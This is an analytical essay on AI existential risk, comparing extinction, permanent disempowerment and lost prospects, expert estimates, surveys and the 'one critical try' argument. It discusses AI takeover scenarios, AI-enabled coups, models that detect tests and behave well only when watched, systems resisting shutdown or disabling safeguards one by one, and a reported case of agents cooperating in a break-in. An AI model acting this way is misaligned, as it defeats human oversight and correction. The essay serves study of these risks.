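By this standard, a world of healthy and contented people who could never catch up with their AI rulers would fall short. An obvious objection is that most people today have almost no influence over the course of civilisation, yet many are happy. Nesov acknowledges that many people feel both disempowered and OK, and so see little difference between disempowerment and eutopia. A farmer who has never affected government policy might reasonably ask what she would lose if an AI system replaced the government and treated her better.

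A person living under permanent AI rule might lose some security, because nobody could correct a mistake that the rulers didn't recognise. This is a strong reason to fear AI rule, but it doesn't show that powerlessness would be bad if nothing ever went wrong.

Suppose people live exactly the same lives in two worlds. In the first, they could change how their civilisation works but never choose to, and in the second, they couldn't change it if they tried. Someone who thinks the second world is worse values self-government for its own sake, while someone who thinks the two are equally good values it only for what it helps people get.

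The definitions of existential catastrophe don't settle whether a comfortable life under AI rule would count as one. Ord's dystopia has little or no value, so such a life would qualify only if it fell far short of what humanity could have had. In Greaves's example of a permanent dictatorship, most people's lives go very badly. Sienicki and Sienicki list permanent disempowerment as a separate kind of existential outcome, even if people are prosperous. But they say it counts only if it curtails humanity's future potential, and that deciding this requires judging which forms of influence matter and whose interests count.

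Part of the disagreement is about scale. Suppose AI systems left people a pleasant Earth and took everything else. If the value of the future depends on how many good lives it contains, that Earth would be worth almost nothing compared with the many galaxies humanity might have filled, and *a* would be close to zero. If what matters is how well people's lives go, however few people there are, *a* might be 0.8 or higher.

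Nesov thinks that if AI systems care just enough about people to keep them alive, many of Yudkowsky's arguments for extinction still work as arguments that disempowerment or worse is nearly inevitable. Showing only that AI systems would spare people therefore doesn't answer those arguments, unless disempowerment is acceptable. Someone whose actual worry is extinction may argue for the broader claim that AI is an existential risk, because it is easier to defend. But they can't assume that people who accept this claim will find every outcome it covers terrible.

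### Whose prospects count?

In the example of the pleasant Earth, AI systems control the rest of the universe. Whether that is a huge loss depends partly on what they do with it and on whether their lives, if they have any, matter morally.

Bostrom's definition refers to intelligent life from Earth, not to humans. Ord writes "humanity", but Greaves takes him to mean something similarly broad. She argues that humans evolving into another species would not in itself be a cause for concern. From an impartial point of view, an AI takeover need not be a catastrophe either, if the AI systems had the intelligence and capacity for feeling that make humans matter. AI systems that felt nothing might also create a good future if they filled it with other beings who lived well.

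If that is right, it was a mistake to count extinction as zero. Let x be the value of the future that AI systems would create after the last human died. The formula then needs an extra term, (1 − s) × x. If everyone died and x were 0.8, the loss would be only 20 percent, so killing eight billion people would not be an existential catastrophe by Greaves's test, even if α were 50 percent.

Many people would find that conclusion monstrous. A defender can reply that the takeover would still be mass murder on an unprecedented scale, and that "existential catastrophe" refers only to damage to the long-run future, not to everything terrible. This reply makes the conclusion less shocking, and it shows that someone could strongly oppose a takeover without believing that it would ruin the future. Parents don't usually want their children replaced by happier strangers, and someone could give special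 weight to humans in a similar way. Greaves distinguishes that view from the impartial one.

Sienicki and Sienicki treat the extinction of *Homo sapiens* as existential because they assume it would also destroy humanity's future prospects. They add that anyone who thinks successors could preserve those prospects would have to define what counts as continuing humanity's future, and might then have to classify extinction differently.

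There are good reasons not to assume that x is high. Nobody knows whether future AI systems would feel anything, or how to tell if their lives were going well. Systems that had taken over would also, by definition, be misaligned. They might still create something valuable, but training would not have made that likely in the way its developers hoped. An argument that x is high therefore needs more than the fact that the systems were intelligent enough to take over.

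Nesov warns that people who want superintelligence for its own sake may recommend it to others as a source of abundance and stability. Their listeners would probably want to know that the people recommending it may accept some risk of human extinction.

Someone who is unsure whether AI successors would be good still has a reason to prefer that people keep control. People in control can study the question for a century and then decide whether to share the future with AI systems or leave it to them. After a takeover, they could no longer make that choice.

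## Cases where survival, control and prospects come apart

People who lose control may still survive and even live well. Six invented cases differ in whether humans survived, whether they regained control and whether they recovered their long-run prospects.

| Case | Did humans survive? | Did they regain control? | Did their prospects return? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captivity: AI systems keep people alive without power | Yes | No | Mostly not |
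| Benevolent rule: an AI system governs well and never hands power back | Yes | No | Yes, unless self-government is essential |
| Costly victory: a war with AI kills five billion people, and humans win | Yes | Yes, if they can also decide what anyone builds next | Probably, if they can rebuild |
| Oligarchy: a few humans rule for good through obedient AI | Yes | The rulers have control and nobody else does | Probably not, but it depends on the rulers |
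| Breakdown: AI takes over, then fails, and leaves scattered survivors | Yes, at least at first | Not until they rebuild | Only if they rebuild |
| Successors: everyone dies, and AI systems build a civilisation that some would admire | No | No | Not for humans, but perhaps for intelligent life from Earth |

### What decides the answers

In the captivity case, an AI system leaves ten million people on a large island and takes everything else. If they live for about 80 years each and the island lasts a billion years, about 125 trillion people will live there, roughly a thousand times as many as have ever lived. That is still tiny compared with the number who might have lived if humanity had settled other galaxies, so if the number of good lives matters, humanity has lost most of its prospects.

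In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne count humanity as not surviving if AI systems become so dominant that people can no longer make meaningful choices. Humanity does survive if AI systems hold political power but leave people much freedom in their private lives. By this definition, the captive islanders have survived if they can marry, travel and argue, but not if they spend their lives in numbered rooms. Cappelen and colleagues say that readers can substitute their own terms without affecting the argument, but add that a stricter notion of doom makes doom less probable.

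A benevolent AI ruler might cure diseases, prevent wars and help people settle other planets, but ignore every request to step down. If it would step down when asked, people would already be in control, even if they never asked. People might struggle to tell which kind of ruler they had, because a system that would refuse could still promise to step down. Whether humanity has regained its prospects depends on whether self-government matters for its own sake and on how long the ruler stays benevolent.

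In the costly victory, about three billion people remain, as many as were alive in 1960. That is easily enough to run an industrial civilisation, but as in ending C, humanity's prospects depend on what the survivors do next. If they won with the help of other AI systems that they can't oversee, control may only have passed from one group of AI systems to another. Some people would refuse to call this a recovery after five billion deaths, and they would be right about the people who died.

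*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes how an oligarchy could arise. Anyone who wants to seize a country today needs soldiers and officials to cooperate, and they may refuse. AI systems that could do their jobs would remove this obstacle. A head of state might replace soldiers and officials with systems loyal to him alone. Someone at an AI company might secretly train a model to serve him, then wait for governments and armies to adopt it. Or a small group might keep the most capable systems to itself and use them to plan a coup or design weapons.

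The AI systems in this case don't escape, and they do what the plotters want, so progress in alignment could make the coup easier. A few humans end up with more control than anyone has ever had, and everyone else is as powerless as the islanders.

People disagree about whether rule by human oligarchs would be better than rule by a misaligned AI system. The oligarchs would share some ordinary human tastes, and over thousands of years they or their heirs might become kinder. But people who seize absolute power are likely to be more ruthless than most, and they might want to humiliate their subjects, which an indifferent AI system would not.

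The definition of regaining control is hard to apply to the breakdown case. Suppose that 50,000 people are left, in groups of a few hundred. No AI system rules them, but they did nothing to stop the original system, and they don't yet control very much. The power to decide what anyone builds next means little to people who can't make a light bulb. If a working copy of the system survives in storage, their descendants might restart it by accident.

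Their survival is also uncertain. Small groups that rarely meet might die out, and Cappelen and colleagues count a drastic fall in population that lasts for thousands of years as a failure to survive. Whether the groups could rebuild is largely a factual question. Books, tools and metal left in the ruins could help them, but they might still struggle because earlier generations had used up the coal and ore that were easiest to reach.

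In the successors case, people disagree about whose prospects count and whether the AI systems have lives that matter. Even the answer to whether humanity survived could change if the successors were digital copies of people who had freely agreed to be uploaded. Greenblatt would count those people as alive, so humanity could have survived even if no human bodies remained.

### Which combinations are impossible

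Whether humans survive, whether they regain control and whether anyone's prospects return are three yes-or-no questions with eight combinations of answers. Two combinations are impossible, because humans can't regain control if none of them are alive, whether or not prospects return. The three questions have to be about the same moment. Suppose the last survivors switch off the AI system and then starve. They were alive when they regained control, but combining an answer from before the famine with one from after it could suggest that they weren't.

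Two more combinations are possible only on some views about what matters. Humanity's prospects can recover under permanent AI rule only if they don't require self-government, and after extinction only if a future without humans can count as humanity's.

That leaves four combinations that everyone should accept as possible. All three answers can be yes, as in a costly victory followed by a good recovery, or all three can be no, as in ending A. People can survive without control or prospects, as in most versions of captivity. They can also survive and regain control but lose their prospects. For example, they might win the war on a planet that can now support only a few foragers, or win it in good shape and then set up a government that bans all science forever.

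If humans have regained control, some of them have survived. No other answer about survival, control or prospects strictly implies another, so an argument from survival to good prospects, or from loss of control to extinction, needs a further premise.

### Christiano's three figures

People who estimate the probability of AI "doom" often don't specify which of these outcomes they mean. In 2023, Paul Christiano published separate guesses to avoid this confusion. He gave a 22 percent chance of an AI takeover, a 20 percent chance that most humans die within ten years of the development of AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete, and a 46 percent chance that humanity irreversibly messes up its future in the same period.

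These figures overlap, so adding them would be a mistake. His smaller guesses divide the possibilities like this:

| Outcome | Chance | Which of the three figures include it |
|---|---|---|
| AI takes over and most people die | 11% | All three |
| AI takes over and most people live | 11% | Takeover, worse future |
| Most people die without an AI takeover | 9% | Deaths, worse future |
| Something else ruins the future | 15% | Worse future |
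| None of these | 54% | None |

The top two rows add up to the 22 percent for takeover, with 15 points from systems that humans build and 7 from systems that AI builds later. The deaths without a takeover have causes such as a more destructive war or terrorism. The 15 percent for other ways of ruining the future includes permanent dystopias and unwise commitments, so an oligarchy would probably belong there.

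By these guesses, a takeover has an even chance of killing most people, which is close to Greenblatt's later guess that a takeover would kill about half of humanity on average. Christiano could honestly have answered either 20 or 46 percent if asked only for his "probability of doom".

The 46 percent depends on some debatable choices. It includes all 9 points for mass death without a takeover, although people might recover from a war that killed most of them. Christiano said in a comment that he had assumed the chance of most people dying this way was about the same as the chance of extinction, and that he wasn't sure this was right. The total also includes every takeover, although he said a takeover might not be objectively terrible. He used "takeover" to mean rule by AI systems that neither share human values nor care a lot about helping people, so the benevolent ruler wouldn't count. But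 some captives might live well, and a person who thought that was good enough could subtract several points.

Christiano warned that his numbers changed from day to day and that readers should treat them as having half a significant figure. They are also more than three years old. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, quotes him as now seeing "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". He sounds more alarmed, but the quote includes no number to compare with his earlier 22 percent. It also refers to control, not deaths, although the headline is about extinction.

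### Carlsmith's six steps and a reviewer's dissent

Joe Carlsmith, in his report on power-seeking AI for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimates the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2070. The report covers systems that are very capable, make plans, and understand what they could gain by having power over people. Carlsmith divides the path to catastrophe into six steps and estimates the chance of each, assuming all the earlier ones have happened. Aschenbrenner (2021), who reviewed the report, gave different odds for three of the steps in *Alignment report reviewer questions*.

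| Step, given the ones before it | Carlsmith | Aschenbrenner |
|---|---|---|
| People can build such systems, and can afford to | 65% | 25% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 80% |
| Safe systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that look attractive | 40% | 40% |
| Misaligned systems seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 65% |
| This grows until it permanently disempowers nearly everyone | 40% | 20% |
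| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 50% |
| All six | About 5% | About 0.5% |

Carlsmith called his numbers highly unstable and gave a range of 0.1 to 40 percent. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10 percent.

None of the steps is about extinction. The last three separately cover a terrible failure, a permanent loss of control and a loss of humanity's prospects. Multiplying the chances of the first four steps gives a 13.5 percent chance of a trillion-dollar failure. Carlsmith thinks 40 percent of such failures would lead to permanent disempowerment, which gives a 5.4 percent chance of a failure that permanently disempowers people and an 8.1 percent chance of one that doesn't. By his original numbers, people would more often than not keep or regain control after a trillion-dollar failure. This result applies less to systems that could certainly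 defeat humanity, because a much weaker system could do a trillion dollars' worth of damage.

Aschenbrenner disagrees mainly about what he calls correction and catastrophe. On correction, he argues that rivals already keep powerful agents with bad aims in check. His examples are Amazon and China, which has a large army and the brainpower of 1.4 billion people. A misaligned AI system would likewise face other AI systems, including ones built to defend computers against attack. Governments could also stop shipments of computer chips or fire missiles at data centres. He thinks AI systems could take over only if many of them failed in the same way and deceived people together, or if one suddenly became far stronger than everything else.

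Carlsmith replied that rivalry among AI systems need not help humans. No single person rules the world, and people compete with one another, but chimpanzees still have no power. Many AI systems could be misaligned at once because nobody had learned how to align them. Running a trained system also takes much less computing power than training it, so cutting off the supply of chips might come too late. Aschenbrenner hoped a frightening failure would lead to a worldwide halt while people worked on alignment. Carlsmith thought few systems would be strong enough to cause such a halt but too weak to win.

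The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 gives some support to Carlsmith's view that AI systems could cooperate with each other. Hundreds of OpenAI's agents cooperated even though the company had tried to keep them apart. But they belonged to one company and faced the same test, so their behaviour doesn't show that American and Chinese military systems would cooperate. Even if those systems fought each other, as Aschenbrenner expects, humans, like the chimpanzees in Carlsmith's analogy, would be no better off.

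Aschenbrenner gives two reasons why AI systems gaining power might not be catastrophic. The first is that if correction is easy, people will stop the worst systems, so those that do gain power will mostly be ones that nobody tried very hard to stop. His example is a system that maximises GDP and neglects opera, whose rule would be more like losing an election than being conquered by the Nazis. The second is that AI systems might have better values than people, because evolution was a crude process and still produced creatures with a sophisticated morality.

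Carlsmith doubted that truly maximising GDP would turn out well, because the link between GDP and human welfare might break if a system pushed GDP far enough. He thought the systems' aims would probably have nothing to do with what people care about, though he didn't expect the systems to be evil. He also saw no reason why training a system to get clicks on a website should give it anything like human morality.

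Aschenbrenner's first argument shows that the odds for the last two steps depend on each other. If people could easily stop bad systems, they would tend to stop the worst ones, so the takeovers that still happened would be milder than average. It would therefore be odd to combine his optimism about correction with Carlsmith's 95 percent for catastrophe, or the reverse.

But he may have counted this consideration twice. He says his 20 percent for disempowerment mostly covers cases that are already catastrophic and leaves out the subtle ones. The chance that those cases are catastrophic should then be close to 100 percent, not 50, which would make his total about 1 percent instead of 0.5. His other argument, about AI systems having better values, could justify a lower figure only if he had not already used it to decide which cases were catastrophic. He acknowledges that his views don't fit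 Carlsmith's steps very well.

### Separate priors for extinction and control

Another way to estimate these risks is to look at how often similar things have happened before. Freitas-Groff's *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* collects comparisons such as the effects of humans on other species, the power of governments and companies, and the history of dangerous inventions. It uses them to calculate priors, starting estimates that people should then adjust based on more specific arguments.

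His priors for human extinction caused by AGI by 2070 range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, with averages between about 0.03 and 4 percent, depending on the method. His priors for AGI control over the resources humans have now range from 5 to 60 percent, with averages between about 16 and 26 percent. He concludes that AI systems are likely to control much more of the world than the risk of extinction alone would suggest.

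The prior for extinction is a probability, but the prior for control is an expected share of resources. A prior of 20 percent for control could mean a one-in-five chance that AI systems control everything, or it could mean that they are certain to control a fifth of everything and leave people the rest. In the second case, people might still govern themselves.

Freitas-Groff says that existential risk should fall between the risk of extinction and the risk of AI control. It should be higher than the risk of extinction because it also includes permanent disempowerment, and lower than the risk of AI control because control might increase human potential in some cases. This is a reasonable rough guide, but the upper limit isn't strict. An AI system with a tenth of the world's resources could still disempower everyone if that tenth included all the weapons.

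The comparison with other species also fails to show the gap. Using a weighted average, Freitas-Groff finds that a newly dominant species drives 6.7 percent of other species extinct and takes 6 percent of their resources. A different kind of average lowers both figures, but extinction is still the larger. The high priors for control come mostly from other comparisons, such as those with governments and companies, which hold a great deal but haven't wiped out humanity. Forecasts of how much work AI could do also raise the average, but a system that does most of the work doesn't necessarily control anything. Freitas-Groff calls those economic estimates very naïve and probably unrealistic.

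### What the surveys ask

The best-known surveys of AI researchers combine extinction and disempowerment. The research group AI Impacts ran four of them, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to its *FAQ*. For the general risk question in the 2023 survey, researchers estimated the probability that AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5 percent and the mean was 16.2 percent, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026).

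A researcher who is certain that humanity will survive but sees a 10 percent chance of permanent AI rule would give the same answer, 10 percent, as one who sees a 10 percent chance that everyone dies. The median answer is therefore an upper limit on the median estimate for extinction alone, which could be anywhere between zero and that limit.

It is also unclear which of the six cases respondents would include. The successors case counts because everyone dies, and the costly victory doesn't count. Captivity probably does. Benevolent rule is permanent, but a respondent might not call it severe. In an oligarchy, most people lose all their power, but it isn't obvious that "the human species" does. The breakdown is severe but may not be permanent. Two researchers with the same expectations could therefore give different answers because they read the question differently.

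Journalists often dropped the second half of the question. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes headlines about the 2023 survey as variations on a 5 percent chance that AI could wipe out humanity.

AI Impacts published its newest survey in September 2026, although researchers had answered it in December 2024. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio, the median answer to the general question had doubled to 10 percent, while the mean had risen only to 18.3. Across three versions of the question, 51 percent of researchers gave at least 10 percent, and 26 percent gave at least 25. The doubling probably exaggerates how much opinion changed. People like round numbers, and if many of them choose either 5 or 10 percent, a small shift can move the median from one to the other. The median barely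 reached 10 percent, since only 51 percent of answers were that high.

AI Impacts invited people at 19,874 email addresses, received 2,052 responses and analysed 1,580 of them after removing those from people it had invited by mistake. The remaining respondents had all published at leading AI venues in 2023. Portfolio reports that the survey probably underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, which now publish less at those venues. The answers also predate all AI developments in 2025 and 2026.

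The survey results depend on how the question is worded. In the 2023 survey, between 41.2 and 51.4 percent of respondents put the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment above 10 percent, depending on the version of the question, according to a passage quoted in IFLScience's *Many Artificial Intelligence Researchers Think There's A Chance AI Could Destroy Humanity*. Another question asked how good or bad AI that outperforms humans at every task would be. Only 38 percent put the chance of "extremely bad" outcomes, such as human extinction, at 10 percent or more. That question assumed that such AI would exist, which should have made a terrible outcome seem more likely. Perhaps some respondents thought of disempowerment only when a question mentioned it.

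Others have since reused the joint wording. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that the median answer from an audience at Harvard before the event was between 40 and 60 percent, although the question was slightly different and the audience had chosen to come. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, put the question to 241 language models but warns that their answers probably echo their training data, including published polls of experts. If so, the answers aren't independent support for the researchers' 10 percent.

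Individual experts are no more consistent. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade above 10 percent. That estimate is about survival alone. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes Yoshua Bengio's 20 percent for AI turning out "catastrophic", and a range of 10 to 25 percent from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for something going catastrophically wrong "on the scale of human civilization". These two estimates could cover any of the six cases except perhaps benevolent rule. The three men's figures shouldn't be used to rank how worried they are, because the figures may refer to different outcomes.

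Some surveys define catastrophe by deaths or money. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk. They judged that, if the world carried on as usual, 18 of the 24 had a more than 10 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome between 2025 and 2030, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses. A pandemic that people contained within a year could easily qualify, and so would the costly victory. But an AI system that took power permanently without killing anyone or disturbing the markets would meet neither threshold.

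## Which kind of recovery the one-chance argument has to rule out

An AI system that took power permanently without killing anyone would leave people no second attempt at building AI safely. The best-known statements of the one-chance argument are nevertheless about death. Whether the argument needs anyone to die depends on what its third premise means:

1. AI will at some point be able to overpower humanity.
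2. Before that point, people can test AI only under different conditions.
3. If AI fails at that point, people can't correct the failure.
4. So the first attempt to run AI that powerful must succeed.

A failure here is a takeover by misaligned AI systems.

### How the premises fit together

Yudkowsky and Soares defend premise 1 partly by noting that some AI company executives openly plan to build superintelligence and have strong profit incentives to succeed, according to Lawfare's review of their book. MIRI adds that AI is not limited to human ability. Carlsmith is less sure. In *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*, he suggests that people might keep the rest of the world strong enough to prevent any single AI system from ever being able to take over.

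Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate premise 2 with a story about Bob, a mock dictator whom the townspeople could still beat up. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the writers of *AI 2027*, adds in a comment under *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* that an AI system, unlike a rocket, might try to work out whether it is being tested, and could then behave well only when it thinks it is. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) claims more generally that even if people agreed on exactly what they wanted a complex AI system to do, they might have no way to guarantee that it would do so in all the conditions in which they used it.

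Premises 1 and 3 are enough for the conclusion. Premise 2 explains why the first attempt might go wrong, and having only one chance is frightening if there is a substantial risk of failing. Carlsmith points out that taking a sip from a bottle of water is also a critical try, because anyone who drinks poison may not live to learn from it. Nobody worries about this, since bottled water is hardly ever poisonous. People also got the moon landing right the first time, after practising in similar conditions with less at stake.

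### The third premise in three senses

"Can't correct" could mean that nobody survives, that nobody regains control, or that humanity's long-run prospects never return.

| Premise 3 says that | Would this rule out a second attempt? | Could people lose their second attempt without it? |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody survives | Yes | Yes, if the survivors never regain power |
| People never regain control | Yes, if they can't decide what anyone builds next | Only in unusual cases, such as a collapse that leaves nobody able to build AI |
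| Humanity's prospects never return | Not always | Yes, under benevolent AI rule |

Extinction would rule out a second attempt, but other outcomes could too. A defender of the argument can accept Greenblatt's guess that a takeover has a 75 percent chance of leaving survivors and still hold that there would be no second attempt.

The one-chance argument depends on what people have lost control of. People could never remove the hypothetical program that fills the world's computers and only wastes electricity, but they could still build and test other systems. The argument works only if AI systems take away people's power to decide what anyone builds next.

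Losing humanity's prospects is neither sufficient nor necessary for losing the chance to try again. People who defeated the AI systems and then banned all science forever would have given up most of humanity's prospects, but they could have tried again. Under a benevolent AI ruler, humanity might have excellent prospects but no second attempt.

So the argument needs only a lasting loss of control. This is nearly true by definition, because people who can decide what anyone builds next can decide to try again. The factual dispute is whether a takeover would deprive people of that power for good. One reason to think it would is the claim that AI systems will resist attempts to switch them off. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) examines whether the leading versions of this claim support what it calls "Catastrophic Shutdown Difficulty", and suggests that a clearer view of the problem may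 cause trouble for traditional arguments that AI is an existential risk. A defender of premise 3 has to show that switching the systems off would be impossible or nearly impossible, not just difficult.

Some writers already base the one-chance argument on losing control of AI, without saying so. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a work of legal scholarship, says that people may have "only one shot at getting this right" with AI, unlike with climate change or biodiversity loss. The concern is that AI is code that anybody with enough computing power can run, and that people may be unable to contain its spread. That concern would be just as serious if everyone survived.

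### If the new rulers are kind

One objection is that a benevolent takeover isn't a failure at all. If AI systems govern well, people may not want a second attempt.

Yudkowsky seems to accept something like this. A commenter on his essay asked about the "country of geniuses in a datacenter" that Dario Amodei expects. Yudkowsky replied that it would count as a victory if those systems could stabilise the Earth and were smart enough to notice when they couldn't align their successors. People would then depend on AI systems to make the later attempts, so he doesn't judge success by whether humans can still try again themselves.

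A successful handover to AI can be as irreversible as a takeover, so whether either is a disaster depends on humanity's prospects afterward. Someone who thinks people could live well under AI rule can accept premises 1 to 3 and still not be very afraid.

### How much a second attempt is worth

Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability p, and that after a failure there is a chance q that people can try again. Let P be the chance that they eventually succeed. They succeed immediately with probability p. With probability (1 − p) × q, they fail but get to try again, and are then back where they started, with the same chance P. So P = p + (1 − p)qP, which gives:

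P = p / (1 − (1 − p)q)

If each attempt has a 30 percent chance of success, the results are as follows.

| Chance of trying again after a failure (q) | Chance of eventual success (P) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 |
| 0.05 | 0.31 |
| 0.5 | 0.46 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 |

Someone who thinks that q, the chance of a second attempt, is 0.05 would be wrong to call a second attempt impossible, but has almost as much reason to get the first one right as someone who thinks that q is zero.

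The formula also addresses the objection that survivors would have a second chance. Survivors can try again only if they regain control, so q is the chance that people survive multiplied by the chance that survivors regain control. With Greenblatt's 75 percent chance of survival, q can't be higher than 0.75. If survivors have a 5 percent chance of regaining control, q is only about 0.04 and P is 0.308. Making survival certain would raise P to 0.311. If survival stayed at 75 percent but survivors had a 50 percent chance of regaining control, P would be 0.41.

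These results assume that p and q never change, that people can keep trying as long as they keep getting chances, and that one success ends the danger. None of these assumptions is realistic. In particular, survivors would learn something from a failure. If they learned enough to make their second attempt certain to succeed, P would be p + (1 − p)q, which is 0.335 if q is 0.05 and 0.65 if q is 0.5. When q is small, even learning that much raises P only a little, because people would probably not get a second attempt after a failure.

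Survivors might also do worse the second time. They might have lost their best researchers, or be in a hurry to build AI systems that could protect them from their neighbours. If p fell to 0.1 after the first failure and q was 0.5, P would be 0.36 instead of 0.46.

Learning before the first attempt is more valuable when q is low. If q is 0.05, raising p from 0.3 to 0.4 in advance brings P to 0.41, much higher than a perfect lesson learned after the first attempt would. It is therefore important to know how much people can learn from weaker systems.

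### Two space probes

Yudkowsky published *Irretrievability* on 4 May 2026 to explain what he means when he says that humanity gets one shot. Two of his main examples come from space exploration, and nobody died in either.

NASA's Viking 1 had been working on the surface of Mars for six years when its battery began to wear out. Its engineers had designed the lander to receive new software by radio so that they could deal with problems like this. In November 1982, they sent an update to protect the battery. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, so the lander could no longer receive updates, including one that would have fixed the mistake. The engineers tried to work out where the antenna might be pointing, but never regained contact.

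The update broke the means of correcting the lander without destroying the lander itself, so the example supports the control reading of premise 3. Yudkowsky's own lesson is that being able to send updates never made the lander accessible, just as wings don't make an aeroplane weightless. If the updating system developed any fault, the engineers couldn't go and repair the lander, because it was on another planet.

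An essay on Anthropic's alignment blog proposes that developers build many largely independent ways to detect misalignment in a model, then correct course when they find it. It compares these safeguards to the bumpers that keep a beginner's bowling ball out of the gutter. Independence works well against the Viking problem, because a single mistake is less likely to disable every safeguard at once, but less well against a system that looks for the safeguards and disables them one by one.

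The other probe, Mars Observer, illustrates premise 2. NASA lost contact with it in 1993, three days before it was due to enter Mars orbit. The best guess is that fuel and oxidiser vapour leaked past a valve, built up in the pipes during eleven months of weightlessness and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA knew all the relevant physics and could test the probe in a vacuum chamber, but couldn't reproduce those eleven months on the ground. Yudkowsky argues that AI developers understand their systems far less well than NASA understood space.

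NASA could send more probes after losing Mars Observer. Yudkowsky himself says the loss was final for the people who had staked their careers on the mission, but not for humanity. The same event can leave one group without another attempt and cost another group some money. For AI, the group that matters is humanity, and no larger group could try again on its behalf.

### Who would free humanity?

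France is Yudkowsky's third main example. From 1929, it built the Maginot Line, a chain of forts meant to prevent a sudden German victory. French planners left a gap at the Ardennes, a forest they thought would take an invader at least three days to cross, and probably a week. In May 1940, the Germans crossed the forest quickly, and France fell. Yudkowsky jokes that France then went back to a saved game from 1929 and extended its forts to cover the gap. He compares its real position to gambler's ruin, in which a gambler who loses everything has nothing left to bet.

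But France did get another chance to defend itself. Most of its people survived the war, its allies liberated most of the country in 1944, and it later joined a military alliance and built nuclear weapons. A commenter noted that France suffered fewer than half as many casualties in the Second World War as in the First. *Irretrievability* says only that Germany held the country for most of the war.

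Yudkowsky could correctly reply that France lost the war it had prepared for, and that the forts played no part in its rescue. For four years, tens of millions of survivors couldn't free their country by themselves, so France is a good example of how little survival raises q. It regained control mainly because Britain, the United States and others had armies and factories that Germany hadn't captured.

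It is hard to say who could put humanity back in control after an AI takeover. Unconquered countries could, but a complete takeover would leave none. Well-aligned AI systems could if they had survived the takeover with enough machines of their own. Yudkowsky doubts that people can count on rival superintelligences, because he expects them to make a deal with one another that excludes humans. Even friendly systems might never hand control back to people. The aliens and distant civilisations in Greenblatt's case for survival would have less reason to bargain for human control than for human survival, and might be too far away to check whether people had regained control.

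Whether the loser can recover also depends on what the winner wants. The same commenter, drawing on military historians, wrote that French planners hadn't expected a defeat to bring a permanent occupation of Paris. If France had lost the First World War, it might have given up some colonies and a lot of money, but it could then have rearmed. AI systems that wanted only a few resources might likewise leave people strong enough to try again, but systems that saw human-built rivals as a threat would not.

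War is also an odd example for a pessimist because one side's failure is the other's success. Another commenter pointed out that Germany, too, had only one try at its invasion, and it succeeded. Having only one try therefore doesn't make failure likely. To show that failure is likely with AI, Yudkowsky needs his other arguments about how hard alignment is.

### Do earlier failures teach people enough?

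Christiano, like Collier, thinks that people can learn from systems too weak to take over. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), he accepts that people have to get alignment right on the first critical try, but rejects the claim that "you can't learn anything about alignment" before then. He accuses Yudkowsky of often equating the two claims. Sam Marks, another alignment researcher, complained that talk of a first critical try downplays what people can learn from non-critical tries.

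In the comments on *Irretrievability*, Oliver Habryka, who helps run LessWrong, collected remarks like these and said they were aimed at a position Yudkowsky doesn't hold. He and others argued that the question is whether people can learn enough, and that nobody denies they can learn something. One commenter compared it to a painter asking whether she will sell enough paintings to cover the rent, when it doesn't help to tell her that selling paintings brings in money.

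This is fair to the 2026 essay, which says that NASA learned from its earlier probes and still lost Mars Observer. But the critics were answering the 2022 list, which is much more pessimistic about such lessons, so this is less fair to them.

Marks then restated his view, leaving a real disagreement. He thinks AI systems at each level of ability have some chance of causing an irrecoverable catastrophe by killing or disempowering humanity. People can change that chance considerably by preparing with the help of weaker systems. They can study how those systems go wrong, make the rest of the world harder to attack, and have the systems do useful alignment research. How much this helps depends on how much time people have, how well they use it, and how similar the weaker systems are to the stronger ones.

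In the formula, Marks is talking about p, while premise 3 is about q. Both sides could agree that q is close to zero and still disagree about whether p is 0.1 or 0.9. Another commenter similarly said that the dispute is about how well lessons carry over, a quantitative question that the essay doesn't settle. Analogies with space probes can show that good engineers sometimes fail, but not how often AI developers will.

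Lessons from small systems carry over badly if the danger appears only at full strength. A commenter gave the example of a physicist who fears that a bomb might set fire to the atmosphere. Testing a bomb a tenth as powerful, and then one a fifth as powerful, doesn't make the full-sized test safe. But if AI systems begin to deceive people while they are still bad at it, developers can try different remedies and see which ones work.

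Kokotajlo suggests making a critical try less like a first try, or making it less critical. Realistic tests, and ways to keep a system from noticing that it is being tested, would make the real attempt more like what came before. Layers of monitoring, or paying AI systems to cooperate, would make a mistake less disastrous. Realistic tests raise p, while monitoring can raise q if it lets people stop a takeover partway.

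AI systems may learn from failures too. Another commenter worried that several clumsy takeover attempts could convince the public that misaligned AI isn't very dangerous, while later systems learned from the records how to do better. Repeated attempts would also raise the total risk. If each one had a 5 percent chance of succeeding, there would be a 51 percent chance that at least one of the first 14 succeeded, even if people recovered completely from every failure.

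### What makes a try "first" and "critical"

A commenter under Carlsmith's essay said that if AI kills everyone, there must have been some moment when this became inevitable, and thought that pointing this out adds no information. Others similarly object that the "first critical try" is just the last try under another name, since people will have built many general AI systems before it.

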